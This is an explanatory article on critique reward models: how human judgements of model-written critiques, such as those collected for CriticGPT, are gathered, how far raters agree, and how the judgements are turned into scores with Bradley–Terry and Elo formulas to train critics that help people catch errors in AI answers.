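# Predicting Which Critiques People Prefer, and Using the Predictions to Train Critics

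## What it means to predict which critique a person prefers

A critique reward model is a language model that predicts how people will judge critiques. A critique is a text that points out faults in an answer to a question, and a critic is a language model that writes critiques. Once a reward model can predict which of two critiques a reader would prefer, developers can use its predictions instead of human judgments as the reward when they train a critic to write better critiques.

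Suppose a person has to choose the better of two critiques of a Python function, `n_lists(n)`, that should return n separate empty lists. Its code is `return [[]] * n`. For n = 3, the result prints as three empty lists and looks correct, but all three are the same list in memory, so an item added to one appears in the others. The first critique explains this bug correctly but also claims that the function crashes when n is zero, which is false (it returns an empty list). The second critique correctly points out that the name `n_lists` is not very descriptive and that the function has no comment explaining it, but these problems are minor.

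McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, use this same buggy line as an illustration and ask the same question about critiques in general. One critique is partly wrong but arguably more useful, while the other contains no errors and misses the serious problem. A lot depends on what a false claim costs the reader. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer in daily use at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and value each reported fault like this:

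P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Once we know which remarks are true, we can compare the critiques by how much time they save. For illustration, suppose the warning about the shared list saves an hour of debugging, each remark takes two minutes to check, and the false claim about zero wastes another ten. The first critique then saves 60 − 2 − 2 − 10 = 46 minutes, while the pair of quibbles loses 4. The quibbles would be the better critique only if the false claim wasted more than an hour.

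That is a rule for deciding what a reviewer should report. A critique reward model instead predicts which critique people will say they prefer when they see the two side by side, and people don't compute expected losses. Some will penalize the false claim more than it deserves, and others won't notice that it is false. The model is trained on all of their answers.

### Four roles and the loop that joins them

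An answering model takes a question and produces an answer. A critic takes the question and the answer and writes a critique. A human rater reads all three texts and judges the critique, either alone or against other critiques of the same answer. The critique reward model takes the same three texts and outputs a number that predicts the rater's judgement. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) writes answering as Q → A, criticising as Q, A → C, and judging whether the critique is valid and helpful as Q, A, C → yes or no. In the paper's experiments, a single model learned all of these tasks together, so they don't require separate networks.

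The critic writes several critiques of one answer, and raters compare them. Developers train the reward model on those comparisons. The critic is then trained without human raters. It writes a critique, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the critic to make high-scoring critiques more likely. After enough training, the critic writes differently, so raters can judge a new batch of critiques and the process can repeat.

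Developers borrowed this arrangement from chatbot training, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a chatbot's replies and say which is better. A reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a number instead of text, learns to give the preferred reply the higher number. The chatbot, called the "policy" during this training, then learns to produce replies that get high numbers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as separating what a system should achieve from how it achieves it. The reward model learns the first from people, and the policy learns the second by trial and error. The split is also practical, because reinforcement learning needs far more trials than anyone could judge by hand. And because people only have to recognise a good result, they can in principle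 train a system to do things that they could not do themselves.

The drawback is that the policy learns from the reward model's predictions of what people want, including the wrong ones. A critique reward model carries the same risk, since it is an ordinary reward model applied to critiques.

A complete system can therefore have two reward models, which are easy to confuse. The critique reward model scores only the critic's work. The critic helps people judge answers, and their judgements can train a second reward model, which scores answers and is used to train the answering model. When OpenAI announced its code critic, CriticGPT, in *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), it was beginning to connect the two by giving such critics to the people who compare ChatGPT's replies.

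### Why critiques are worth training

This work is needed because people can judge easy answers well on their own but not harder ones, and a rater who misses a mistake rewards it. As ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its remaining mistakes become harder to see, which OpenAI calls a fundamental limitation of RLHF.

Recent studies of raters support this. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students judged which AI models had correctly solved problems about digital logic circuits. On seven questions where no model matched the official solution, 68% of the students' judgements labelled a wrong answer correct. This figure may overstate how easily students are fooled, since asking which model got it right could push them to pick one, but that effect is unlikely to account for all the errors. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed a group of evaluators through three rounds of judging and found that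 they took dense answers and long lists of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

A critique changes the rater's task from finding a fault to checking one. Spotting the shared list in `n_lists` takes some knowledge of how Python copies things. Once a critique has named the fault, anyone who can run Python can make three lists, add an item to one and check whether the other two change. Saunders and colleagues' argument relies on bugs being easier to verify than to find. Leike and colleagues had made the broader assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it, but they allowed for exceptions. Checking the answer to a yes-or-no question may take as much work as answering it, because there is little else to evaluate. They expect evaluation to become easier again once the user also asks for an explanation.

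The argument requires finding faults in an answer to be easier than writing a good answer, so that critics can keep up with the models they criticise. It also requires judging a critique to be easier than writing one, so that human raters can keep up with the critics.

Some evidence suggests that models find faults more easily than they avoid them. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models solve open-ended problems in frontier mathematics and then mark their own solutions step by step. On all but a few problems, all three marked a larger share of steps correctly than they had solved correctly. But a model that approved every step would mark exactly the share it had solved correctly, so the result shows only that the models marked better than that, and the margin may be small. The code reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe caught a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction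 of the computation that writing the code had taken. But their test contained only bugs that people had already confirmed, so the result is little evidence of how well the reviewer catches bugs nobody had found.

The important question for a critique reward model is whether people judge critiques more easily than they write them. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, 64 for each of five tasks. Some participants answered a question from scratch. Others saw two people's answers and criticised them before choosing an answer. A third group saw the answers and two critiques of them, and criticised the critiques before choosing. In mathematics, accuracy was 66% in the first group, 83% in the second and 91% in the third. Judging critiques was also faster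 than writing them in every task except mathematics.

However, later participants saw more of other people's work, and that alone could raise their scores. So Wen and colleagues also compared each stage with a majority vote that took about the same total effort. In mathematics, judging critiques still scored higher than a vote among people who answered from scratch, 91% to 82%. Its lead over a vote among people who had criticised the answers was only four points, or fewer than three questions out of 64, and in Chinese reading it had no lead over that vote. The results therefore support a more modest claim, that people who judge critiques do at least as well as people who pool first-hand criticism, usually in less time per person, and feel surer of the result.

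The same participants then judged AI-written material on questions too hard for most of them. On an English test, they scored 34% alone, 59% after reading a small model's answers, and 67% after reading its critiques too. They were not just copying the critiques, because 67% is about five points higher than the critiques' own accuracy. When they also read critiques of the critiques, their score fell to 64%. The pattern seems similar for mathematicians. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewing the faults a grading model finds in a proof is easier than finding them from scratch.

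### The analogy with proof checking, and where it fails

People can often follow a proof line by line even if they could never have discovered it. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much computation they need, makes a similar distinction between finding a solution and checking one. Solutions to problems in the class NP are quick to check, however long they take to find. Leike and colleagues give the example of a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known methods can take exponentially long to find such a trip, but anyone can check a proposed one quickly.

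Saunders and colleagues extend the comparison to critiques. They treat the human as a checker with limited computing power and the model as a prover with no limit at all, then ask which problems the two can solve together. If the model learns by imitating people's answers, it can learn only what people can already solve. If people judge its answers, it can reach problems like those in NP, where it finds the solution and they verify it. Critiques go one level further. An answer a now counts as good if

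for every critique c, a person who reads a and c does not accept c as valid.

The person only has to recognise a sound critique when the critic produces one, and does not have to confirm that the whole answer is correct. A critique reward model learns to predict this judgement. Another level would add critiques of critiques, and so on.

In the analogy, the prover finds a valid critique whenever one exists. Real critics miss flaws, so the better the critic, the more reassuring it is when it finds none. Raters have limits too, since some critiques are as hard to check as the answer. For example, Saunders and colleagues point out that judging a plan for dealing with climate change may raise complex economic questions, and answering those may require predicting the effects of climate change, which brings the rater roughly back to the original problem. They also warn that a misleading critique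 of a good answer may look just like a sound critique of a bad one. The same difficulty can arise on a smaller scale with ordinary code, where McAleese and colleagues note that raters may struggle to validate a critique that makes an obscure claim.

This seriously limits a critique reward model, which learns from what raters accept. Their acceptance is some evidence of whether the fault is real when they can check the critique, but when they can't, the model learns which critiques sound right.

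### Scoring critiques and scoring with critiques

Much of the literature on critiques and reward models doesn't study which critiques people prefer. For example, *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model that writes a critique of an answer before scoring it, so that it can reason about the answer first. This raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better of two answers, by 4.65 percentage points for a smaller model and 5.84 for a larger one. The model learned to write critiques from examples written by a stronger language model.

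*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents Critic-RM, a system that has the same purpose but does not use the stronger teacher. A model writes several critiques of each answer, each with a score for the answer, and the developers keep the critiques whose scores agree with people's preferences between answers. Those preferences are the only human judgements involved, so no one rates the critiques themselves.

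Critique-out-Loud and a critique reward model are easy to confuse because, when scoring, both take a question, an answer and a critique and return a number. But Critique-out-Loud scores the answer, while a critique reward model scores the critique. If both receive the buggy `n_lists` function and a critique that correctly explains the shared list, Critique-out-Loud should return a low number because the function is bad, and the critique reward model should return a high one because the critique is good.

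### From recursive reward modelling to graders of graders

Work on scoring critiques began with recursive reward modelling, a proposal by Leike and colleagues to train a model on a task that people can judge, then have it help them judge a harder one. If the harder task is writing a novel, assistants could summarise the plot and check the grammar for a reader who has no time to read every draft. Saunders and colleagues built a small version in 2022, in which one model helped people by critiquing summaries and another estimated whether a person would find each critique valid and helpful. Their critic learned only by imitating human examples. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues added reinforcement learning, using a reward model of contractors' ratings to train CriticGPT to find bugs in code. Since late 2025 the idea has spread to automatic graders, which write a critique before giving a verdict.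 A grader that chooses between two answers can pick the right one by luck even if its critique is worthless, so developers have begun to score the critique as well. Shao and colleagues did this for graders of mathematical proofs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, did it for graders that compare answers, as did *R-Align* (2026) and, in October 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*. Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues also changed the human input. They start from critiques that people wrote, rather than asking people which of two critiques they prefer, and train a model to predict how well a grader's critique covers the same points.

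## How people judge critiques, and how far they agree

To train a critique reward model, developers need people to read thousands of answers and judge critiques of them. But raters can't easily judge critiques of an answer if they don't know what is wrong with it. When McAleese and colleagues collected judgements for CriticGPT, they addressed this problem in many of the tasks by asking raters to insert a fault into the answer themselves.

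### Inserting a bug

The raters were contractors from the pool OpenAI uses to train ChatGPT, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. A task started with a programming request and ChatGPT's code for it. The contractor then added a subtle bug to the code, a step McAleese and colleagues call tampering. In their example, ChatGPT's version of `n_lists` returns `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, which creates `n` separate lists. The contractor changes this to the buggy `[[]] * n`.

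The contractor then explained the bug in writing, as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. This gives the task a known bug, the reference bug, that a critique either points out or misses.

Contractors also had to check that the bug was hard enough to find. They ran a current critic on the altered code three times, and if it caught the bug every time, they were supposed to write a harder one. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably harder to find, for the researchers as well as the critics. The researchers replaced the critic twice during the months of data collection, so many of the bugs were tested against ChatGPT and many others against an early CriticGPT.

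Another worry was that a critic could learn to spot signs of editing in the code instead of learning to find bugs. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell edited code from the original. Small models did poorly and larger ones did steadily better, which suggests that the edits left no obvious sign.

### Rating four critiques side by side

The same contractor then saw four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one that was the contractor's own explanation of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on six questions. The form did not show where each critique came from, but contractors could presumably recognise their own, and they tended to overrate them.

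| Question | A score of 1 | A score of 7 | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the critique point out the inserted bug? | Definitely missed | Definitely included | Finding the known fault from finding something else |
| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | Missed some | Mentioned all | A thorough critique from one that stops at the first bug |
| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | No | Yes | Important complaints from trivial ones |
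| Does it contain at least one fake problem? | No | Yes | Real faults from hallucinated ones |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise | The substance of a critique from its length |
| How good is it relative to the others? | The worst | The best | Overall preference from all of the above |

McAleese and colleagues call the first measure critique-bug inclusion, and contractors scored it separately for each bug they had inserted. One of the earlier critiques explains the shared list in `n_lists` but also falsely claims that the function crashes when n is zero. It should get a 7 for including the bug and a 7 for including a fake problem. The critique that only complains about the function's name and the missing comment should get a 1 on both, and a 7 for nitpicking.

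These scores don't determine which of the two is better overall. OpenAI told contractors to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks. Here those aims conflict, so the contractor has to weigh them. The reward model learns to predict only the overall rating, and the researchers use the other five questions to understand why people prefer one critic to another. For example, a critic that raises more points tends to catch more bugs but also to invent more of them.

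The last question asks for a comparison, and the researchers treated the other scores as comparisons too. If one critique gets a 1 for thoroughness and another gets a 2, the second counts as more thorough, even though both scores are low. The researchers preferred this because people's scores are more consistent within one comparison than across different tasks. *AesCanvas* (2026), a dataset of critiques of images, relies on the same idea. Two people each read five anonymous critiques of an image and gave each critique a point or no point on four criteria, such as whether it was grounded in what the image shows. A zero meant only that the critique was weaker than the others in its batch. The drawback of relative scores is that some critiques will score well even in a batch of five bad ones.

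To keep the quality up, OpenAI had contractors explain their ratings in writing. A more experienced colleague also reviewed a random sample of each contractor's tasks (a median of 14%).

### Why OpenAI didn't just use ordinary answers

McAleese and colleagues expected several problems if contractors rated critiques of ChatGPT's answers without first tampering with the answers. Obscure claims are hard to check. Omissions are harder, because a contractor has to find a serious bug to notice that a critique missed it. Many answers contain no serious bug, so critiques of them do little to teach a critic what a good catch looks like. Style also affects which critique people prefer, which can make a critic seem better than it is.

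Someone who has just inserted a bug can judge critiques of the code much better. OpenAI explains that it had the same person insert the bug and compare the critiques so that they could easily tell which ones had caught it. An existing collection would also have supplied known bugs, but not in the kind of code that a language model writes.

The drawback is that the bugs are artificial. On average, they were more severe and harder to catch than the bugs contractors had already found in ChatGPT's real answers. A critic trained on them may therefore learn to look for the kinds of mistakes people think of inserting.

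To see whether tampering helped, McAleese and colleagues trained critics using only comparisons on unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs. The result on natural bugs matters more, since critics trained on tampered code have an obvious advantage when tested on tampered code. The researchers used only automated evaluations, with GPT-4 in place of human raters, and the gap was so large that they did not run a human evaluation.

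They suspect that the labels were the cause. Contractors agreed less often about critiques when they had no reference bug, and noisier labels would have produced a worse reward model, which would then have trained a worse critic. This is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out other explanations. Leaving out the tampered code also removed most of the answers that were sure to contain a serious bug, and it may have left the reward model with much less data.

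### How much data there was

McAleese and colleagues do not state how many tasks they collected, but the number can be worked out from the lengths they report. The questions in the tampered tasks total 798,900 tokens (words or pieces of words) and average 109.58, which gives about 7,300 tasks. Those in the unmodified tasks total 528,000 tokens and average 92.45, which gives about 5,700. The answer lengths give almost the same numbers.

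The critique counts are also consistent with the total of 13,000 tasks. Each task had four critiques. For tampered code, models wrote three of them (about 22,000 in all) and the fourth was the contractor's own explanation. For unmodified code, models wrote all four (about 23,000 in all). Four critiques can be paired in six ways, so the 13,000 tasks contain roughly 78,000 pairs. That number overstates the amount of information, because the pairs within a task overlap and a contractor who ranks four critiques makes far fewer than six independent judgements.

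By this estimate, 56% of the tasks involved tampering, or about 60% of the text measured in tokens. Yet the paper says that "the large majority" of the training data came from tampering and doesn't explain the difference. If the table is right, over 40% of the tasks used to train CriticGPT's reward model had no reference bug, so they came from the setting in which contractors agreed less.

### The simpler procedure of 2022

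Two years earlier, Saunders and colleagues had asked much less of their raters. The answers being critiqued were mostly summaries of one aspect of a passage. A labeller saw the passage, a model's summary and 8 to 16 model-written critiques of the summary, and marked each critique as helpful or not. If none was helpful, the labeller said whether a helpful critique was possible. If some were, the labeller could still add a substantively different and better one. The labellers produced 41,724 yes-or-no labels for training and 5,096 for testing. Unlike the CriticGPT data, these labels are public.

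An advantage of a yes-or-no label over a ranking is that a rater can reject every critique. But the label treats all accepted critiques alike. If a summary gets the story's ending wrong and also has an awkward sentence, a critique of either can count as helpful. In some rounds the labellers also marked how severe a fault was, or whether a critique was clearly helpful rather than nitpicky. They also ranked the helpful critiques, but Saunders and colleagues did not use those rankings, which would have shown which critiques the labellers preferred.

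The 2022 project also used an early version of tampering. Some labellers wrote deliberately misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot, and then wrote a critique exposing it. The researchers used both to test whether critiques help people find flaws. McAleese and colleagues later made known flaws a main source of training data for the reward model.

### How often raters agree

When two of Saunders and colleagues' labellers compared the same critiques, they agreed about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They agreed no more often about critiques than about summaries. This is a little disappointing, since the reason for using critiques is that they should be easier to judge than answers. The summaries were not hard to judge, which may partly explain the result, because it left critiques little room to be easier.

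McAleese and colleagues took pairs of code critiques that two contractors had both scored, broke ties at random, and checked whether the contractors preferred the same critique. Agreement on overall preference was low without a reference bug, and clearly better when the contractors had an inserted bug and its description. On the separate questions, contractors agreed most about whether a critique had caught the reference bug, and less about whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or reported a fake problem.

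The description probably helped, but the two sets of code also differed in other ways. The answers without a reference bug were a random sample of low-rated ChatGPT answers, while the inserted bugs were severe and carefully chosen. Two contractors may agree more about critiques of a serious bug because catching it matters so much.

Later figures for agreement on overall preference are no higher. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), three raters compared critiques of answers in five areas, including mathematics, code and dialogue. They also compared the revised answers that a model wrote after reading the critiques. Any two raters agreed on 58.5% to 63% of the preferences between critiques, but on 73.5% to 79.5% of those between revised answers. Critiques may be harder to agree on because two critiques can each make a different valid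 point, and the rater then has to decide which point matters more.

People often disagree about long texts in general. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. They agreed more about reports on law and science than about reports on the arts or daily life. By comparison, the 75% agreement from 2022 is ordinary, and the figures from Yu and colleagues are low. This much disagreement also limits how accurately any model can predict a rater's choice.

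### Narrower questions

If asking about a known bug helps raters agree, narrow questions should help elsewhere too. Research on automated code review gives some support. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model a list of the issues in a code change and asked whether a review covered them. The model's verdicts matched people's about 90% of the time. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) used a general question about usefulness and reports that a person and OpenAI's o3-mini model agreed on 76 of 100 pairs of review comments. Both studies compare people with models, so they are only indirect evidence of how far people agree with each other.

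*From Static to Dynamic* (2026) compares the two kinds of question on the same comments. When model judges decided whether a comment identified a known defect, their agreement with four senior developers was between 0.67 and 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When they scored comments for general quality, it was between 0.55 and 0.60. But the developers had themselves judged whether a comment identified the defect, so model judges asked the same question were always likely to match them better. The result does show that a score for general quality is a poor substitute for checking whether the comment identified the defect.

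Two people can also agree fairly well on narrow questions that don't involve a known bug. In *Issue-Oriented Agent-Based Framework for Automated Review Comment Generation* (2025), two evaluators rated comments for readability, accuracy and whether they fitted the issue's category. Their agreement was 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, which is also 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

The largest test of how far people agree with each other about critiques comes from peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The scientists first said whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance on a three-level scale, and if it had at least some significance, they said whether the evidence for it was sufficient.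 For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms independently. The two agreed on correctness for 85.8% of the criticisms, but on significance for only 59.9%.

Scientists seem to agree more on whether a criticism is correct than on whether it is significant, but this depends on how agreement is corrected for chance. Most of the criticisms were correct, so two people who answered "correct" almost every time would often agree even without reading them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance. Kim and colleagues prefer a different correction, Gwet's AC1, because kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the answers are the same. AC1 was 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance.

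The kappa of 0.28 implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement on correctness. If both scientists rejected criticisms equally often, each rejected about 11% of them, and when one called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 36% of the time. So they mostly agreed about which criticisms were correct, but often disagreed about which were incorrect. This is a problem for anyone training a reward model on such labels, because the model has to learn to recognise false criticisms.

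Knowing the bug doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) asked three expert developers to sort 60 comments by an AI code reviewer into those that identified a known defect, those that made another valid suggestion, and noise. Agreement between pairs of developers ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. Knowing the defect helps only with the first category. To separate valid suggestions from noise, developers still have to decide whether a remark was worth making, much as CriticGPT's contractors had to decide what counted as a nitpick.

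Overall ratings can be consistent when the texts differ enough in quality. In *TADDLE* (2026), a study of deficient peer reviews written by language models, two annotators scored 90 reviews on a five-point scale. Their scores were within one point of each other for 96.7% of the reviews, and they agreed on whether a review was of low or high quality for 84.4%. A sample with many plainly bad reviews is easier to sort than four critiques that have all found a problem, so agreement rates from different studies are hard to compare, even when they use the same measure.

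### What raters disagree about

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of positions in subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics, where nobody can look up the right answer. Language models wrote 478 of them. Expert raters, most of whom co-wrote the paper, scored each critique from 0 to 1 on centrality (how important the attacked point is to the position), strength (how successful the attack is), correctness, clarity, irrelevant material, whether it sticks to a single issue, and overall quality.

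One example shows that raters can agree closely even in philosophy. The position claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all of her beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". That premise only reports what she believes, so the objection fails even though it sounds right, and three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique objects that the second premise includes a claim about what people ought to do, because it calls all her beliefs true. It scored 0.95, 1 and 1. The two critiques are similar in style and start with the same words, so a rater who didn't think the argument through could easily have preferred the wrong one.

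In other cases the raters often disagreed about whether a critique's flaw should lower its score for strength or for centrality. Suppose a critique says that a voting system fails an important test, but the test is actually unimportant. Raters could treat this as a weak attack on a central point or a successful attack on a minor one. Cooper and colleagues therefore advise using only the product of the two scores. Asking separate questions can make a judgement clearer, as it did for CriticGPT, but it can also create disagreements that an overall score would hide.

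To find out how many disagreements were mistakes, four of the experts rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing the results, under instructions not to change a score just because others disagreed. On a measure that combines all the scores, the raters' average distance from the final consensus ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. Some of this movement is automatic, because the final ratings define the consensus, but most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less on the scale from 0 to 1.

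Many disagreements arose because raters had read the position or the critique differently, or had different ideas about how much detail a critique needs before it counts as a refutation. Large differences on correctness often arose because someone had misjudged by eye what share of the claims was true. Critiques written by language models sometimes made a good point and then continued in a way that suggested the point was an accident, and raters disagreed about how much credit to give for such points.

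Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. In one, the raters still found each other's readings of the text implausible. In another, they disagreed about how convincing a thought experiment was, and in the third, about whether the position already accounted for the objection. More careful rating would probably not remove disagreements like these, though it would remove many of the others. But at the pace of those meetings, all the raters would have to meet for about 6,500 hours to discuss the roughly 45,000 model-written critiques in the CriticGPT data.

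## How the judgements become a scoring model

A rater's ranking covers four critiques of one answer. To train a critic, developers need a number for every new critique it writes. They usually get from one to the other with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each critique has a score r(q, a, c), which depends on the question, the answer and the critique. The chance that a rater prefers critique 1 to critique 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

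P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

This is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the gap grows. To compute r, developers take a language model and replace its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number.

Suppose the model scores two critiques 1.2 and 0.4. From the gap of 0.8, it predicts a 69% chance that the rater prefers the first. If the rater does, the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the rater prefers the second, the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17, and training changes the scores more than twice as much. Over many raters, a gap of 0.8 fits best when 69% choose the first critique. The formula does not distinguish between raters who are all unsure and raters who are sure but disagree, which matters when evaluators have different tastes.

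*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the same formula as a special case of a more general probabilistic model. The logistic curve is therefore an assumption about how judgements vary, and other curves are possible.

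### From one ranking to six pairs

Take four critiques of the buggy `n_lists`. A explains the shared list. B explains it too but falsely claims that the function crashes when n is zero. C warns vaguely that the lists may misbehave, and D complains about the function's name. A rater ranks them in that order, while the reward model currently scores them 1.2, 0.4, 0.5 and −1.0. The ranking gives six training pairs:

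| Rater's preference | Score gap | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.8 | 69% | 0.37 |
| A over C | 0.7 | 67% | 0.40 |
| A over D | 2.2 | 90% | 0.11 |
| B over C | −0.1 | 48% | 0.74 |
| B over D | 1.4 | 80% | 0.22 |
| C over D | 1.5 | 82% | 0.20 |

The average loss is 0.34. The model orders five of the six pairs correctly. The pair it gets wrong produces the largest correction, which trains the model to score a correct explanation above a vague warning, even when the explanation comes with a false claim.

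Adding 5 to all four scores would change nothing in the table. The added amount can differ from one answer to the next without affecting the loss, so the loss doesn't make scores comparable between critiques of different answers. Scores can still be useful for comparing such critiques. When McAleese and colleagues used critique scores to decide which of ChatGPT's answers people should review first, putting the highest-scoring critiques first turned up more real problems and fewer hallucinated ones.

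### Elo ratings

McAleese and colleagues compare critics on the Elo scale, best known from chess. The probability that a contractor prefers a critique by critic A to one by critic B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, with one unit of r equal to about 174 Elo points. A lead of 100 points means a 64% win rate, 200 points means 76% and 300 means 85%. The gap of 0.8 above equals about 139 points. Elo gives each critic one rating for all its work, fitted from the comparison results alone. A reward model instead scores each critique from its text, so it can also score new ones.

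The formula can also score individual texts or attempts without a reward model. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) fits it to comparisons between software agents' attempts at the same task. With four attempts it uses all six pairs, but with eight it uses only 20 of the 28 to save work.

On either scale, score differences add. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the model has to predict that A beats C 76% of the time. But raters might prefer A to B for making fewer false claims, B to C for being shorter, and C to A for finding more bugs. If each of these preferences holds two to one, the best the model can do is give all three critiques the same score and predict 50% for every pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the model's limitations, along with its inability to represent ties or to account for which alternatives the rater saw. The last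 limitation could matter for CriticGPT, whose contractors saw four critiques at once.

### Other ways to predict a judgement

Saunders and colleagues trained their model on yes-or-no labels, then read off the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers:

helpfulness score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

This is again a logistic function of a gap, this time between the model's internal scores for "Yes" and "No". Each critique is judged against a fixed standard instead of against another critique. A developer can therefore set a threshold and show no critiques when all of them score below it, which Bradley–Terry scores do not directly support.

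Because the labels treated all helpful critiques alike, a trivial one can score well. One summary contained "principals" where it should have had "principles". The model gave a critique pointing this out a score of 0.70, and the labeller agreed that it was helpful. Another critique, which scored 0.92, correctly objected that nothing in a story supported the summary's claim about a character's anger. The second fault is much more serious than the first, but the scores differ by only 0.22. Saunders and colleagues suspected that their model might favour nitpicks over severe faults, and expected training on severity or on preferences between critiques to help.

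A third approach is regression, where the model predicts the rating a person would give. If it predicts 2.2 and the rating is 3, the loss is the squared error, 0.64. Regression works best when a rating means the same thing every time. CriticGPT's ratings were relative to the other critiques in the batch, so regression would treat the best of a bad batch as excellent. Pairwise training uses only the order of the ratings within a batch.

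Regression and pairwise training were long hard to compare, because datasets usually suited only one of them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected both kinds of label for the same chatbot answers. Annotators rated each answer, then chose the better of two and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained versions of one 70-billion-parameter model on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench. Regression on helpfulness scored 93.0 and the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss scored 91.5.

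Most of that difference came from discarding the strength of the preference. When the researchers multiplied each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to its strength, the pairwise model reached 92.7. Requiring a larger gap for stronger preferences did not improve on 91.5. Training the regression model further on weighted pairs gave 93.7, so the two kinds of label seem to contain different information. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still had an overall preference in 45.5% of cases.

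These results date from 2024 and concern answers, not critiques. The test has also become less informative. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models scored 20 or more points lower on its harder replacement, so a gap of 0.3 on the old test should not be the basis for any choice.

Later work has combined the two methods more closely. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained one network to output both a preference score and ratings for attributes such as correctness and verbosity. When they optimised against it on unfamiliar prompts, it remained more reliable than a network trained on preferences alone, even when they used only its preference score. Averaging the scores of separately trained preference and attribute models worked less well. With best-of-N sampling, which keeps the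 highest-scoring of N outputs, the average did worse than the preference model alone. The attribute model was responsible, because detailed ratings are too scarce to train it well.

### Reasoning before scoring

Critique-out-Loud gained accuracy by writing a critique before scoring, but other early results were mixed. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a model to write a human-style justification before naming the better answer. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while the same model trained to output only the verdict scored 90.0. They cautioned that their dataset was small and its justifications were free-form.

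In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had language models write the critiques instead, and gave each one to the reward model together with the answer. For a 35-billion-parameter model without chat training, critiques from GPT-4 raised the average RewardBench score from 56% to 68%. A chat-trained version of that model scored 69% without critiques. GPT-4's critiques added only about one point to that score, and critiques from the five other models lowered it to between 61% and 66%.

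Newer systems learn to reason by trial and error instead of copying explanations. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to choose the better of two answers either immediately or after reasoning. It averaged 77.6 over three tests when it chose immediately and 84.2 when it reasoned first. A third version that reasoned only when unsure scored 84.3 and used 22.5% fewer tokens than reasoning every time.

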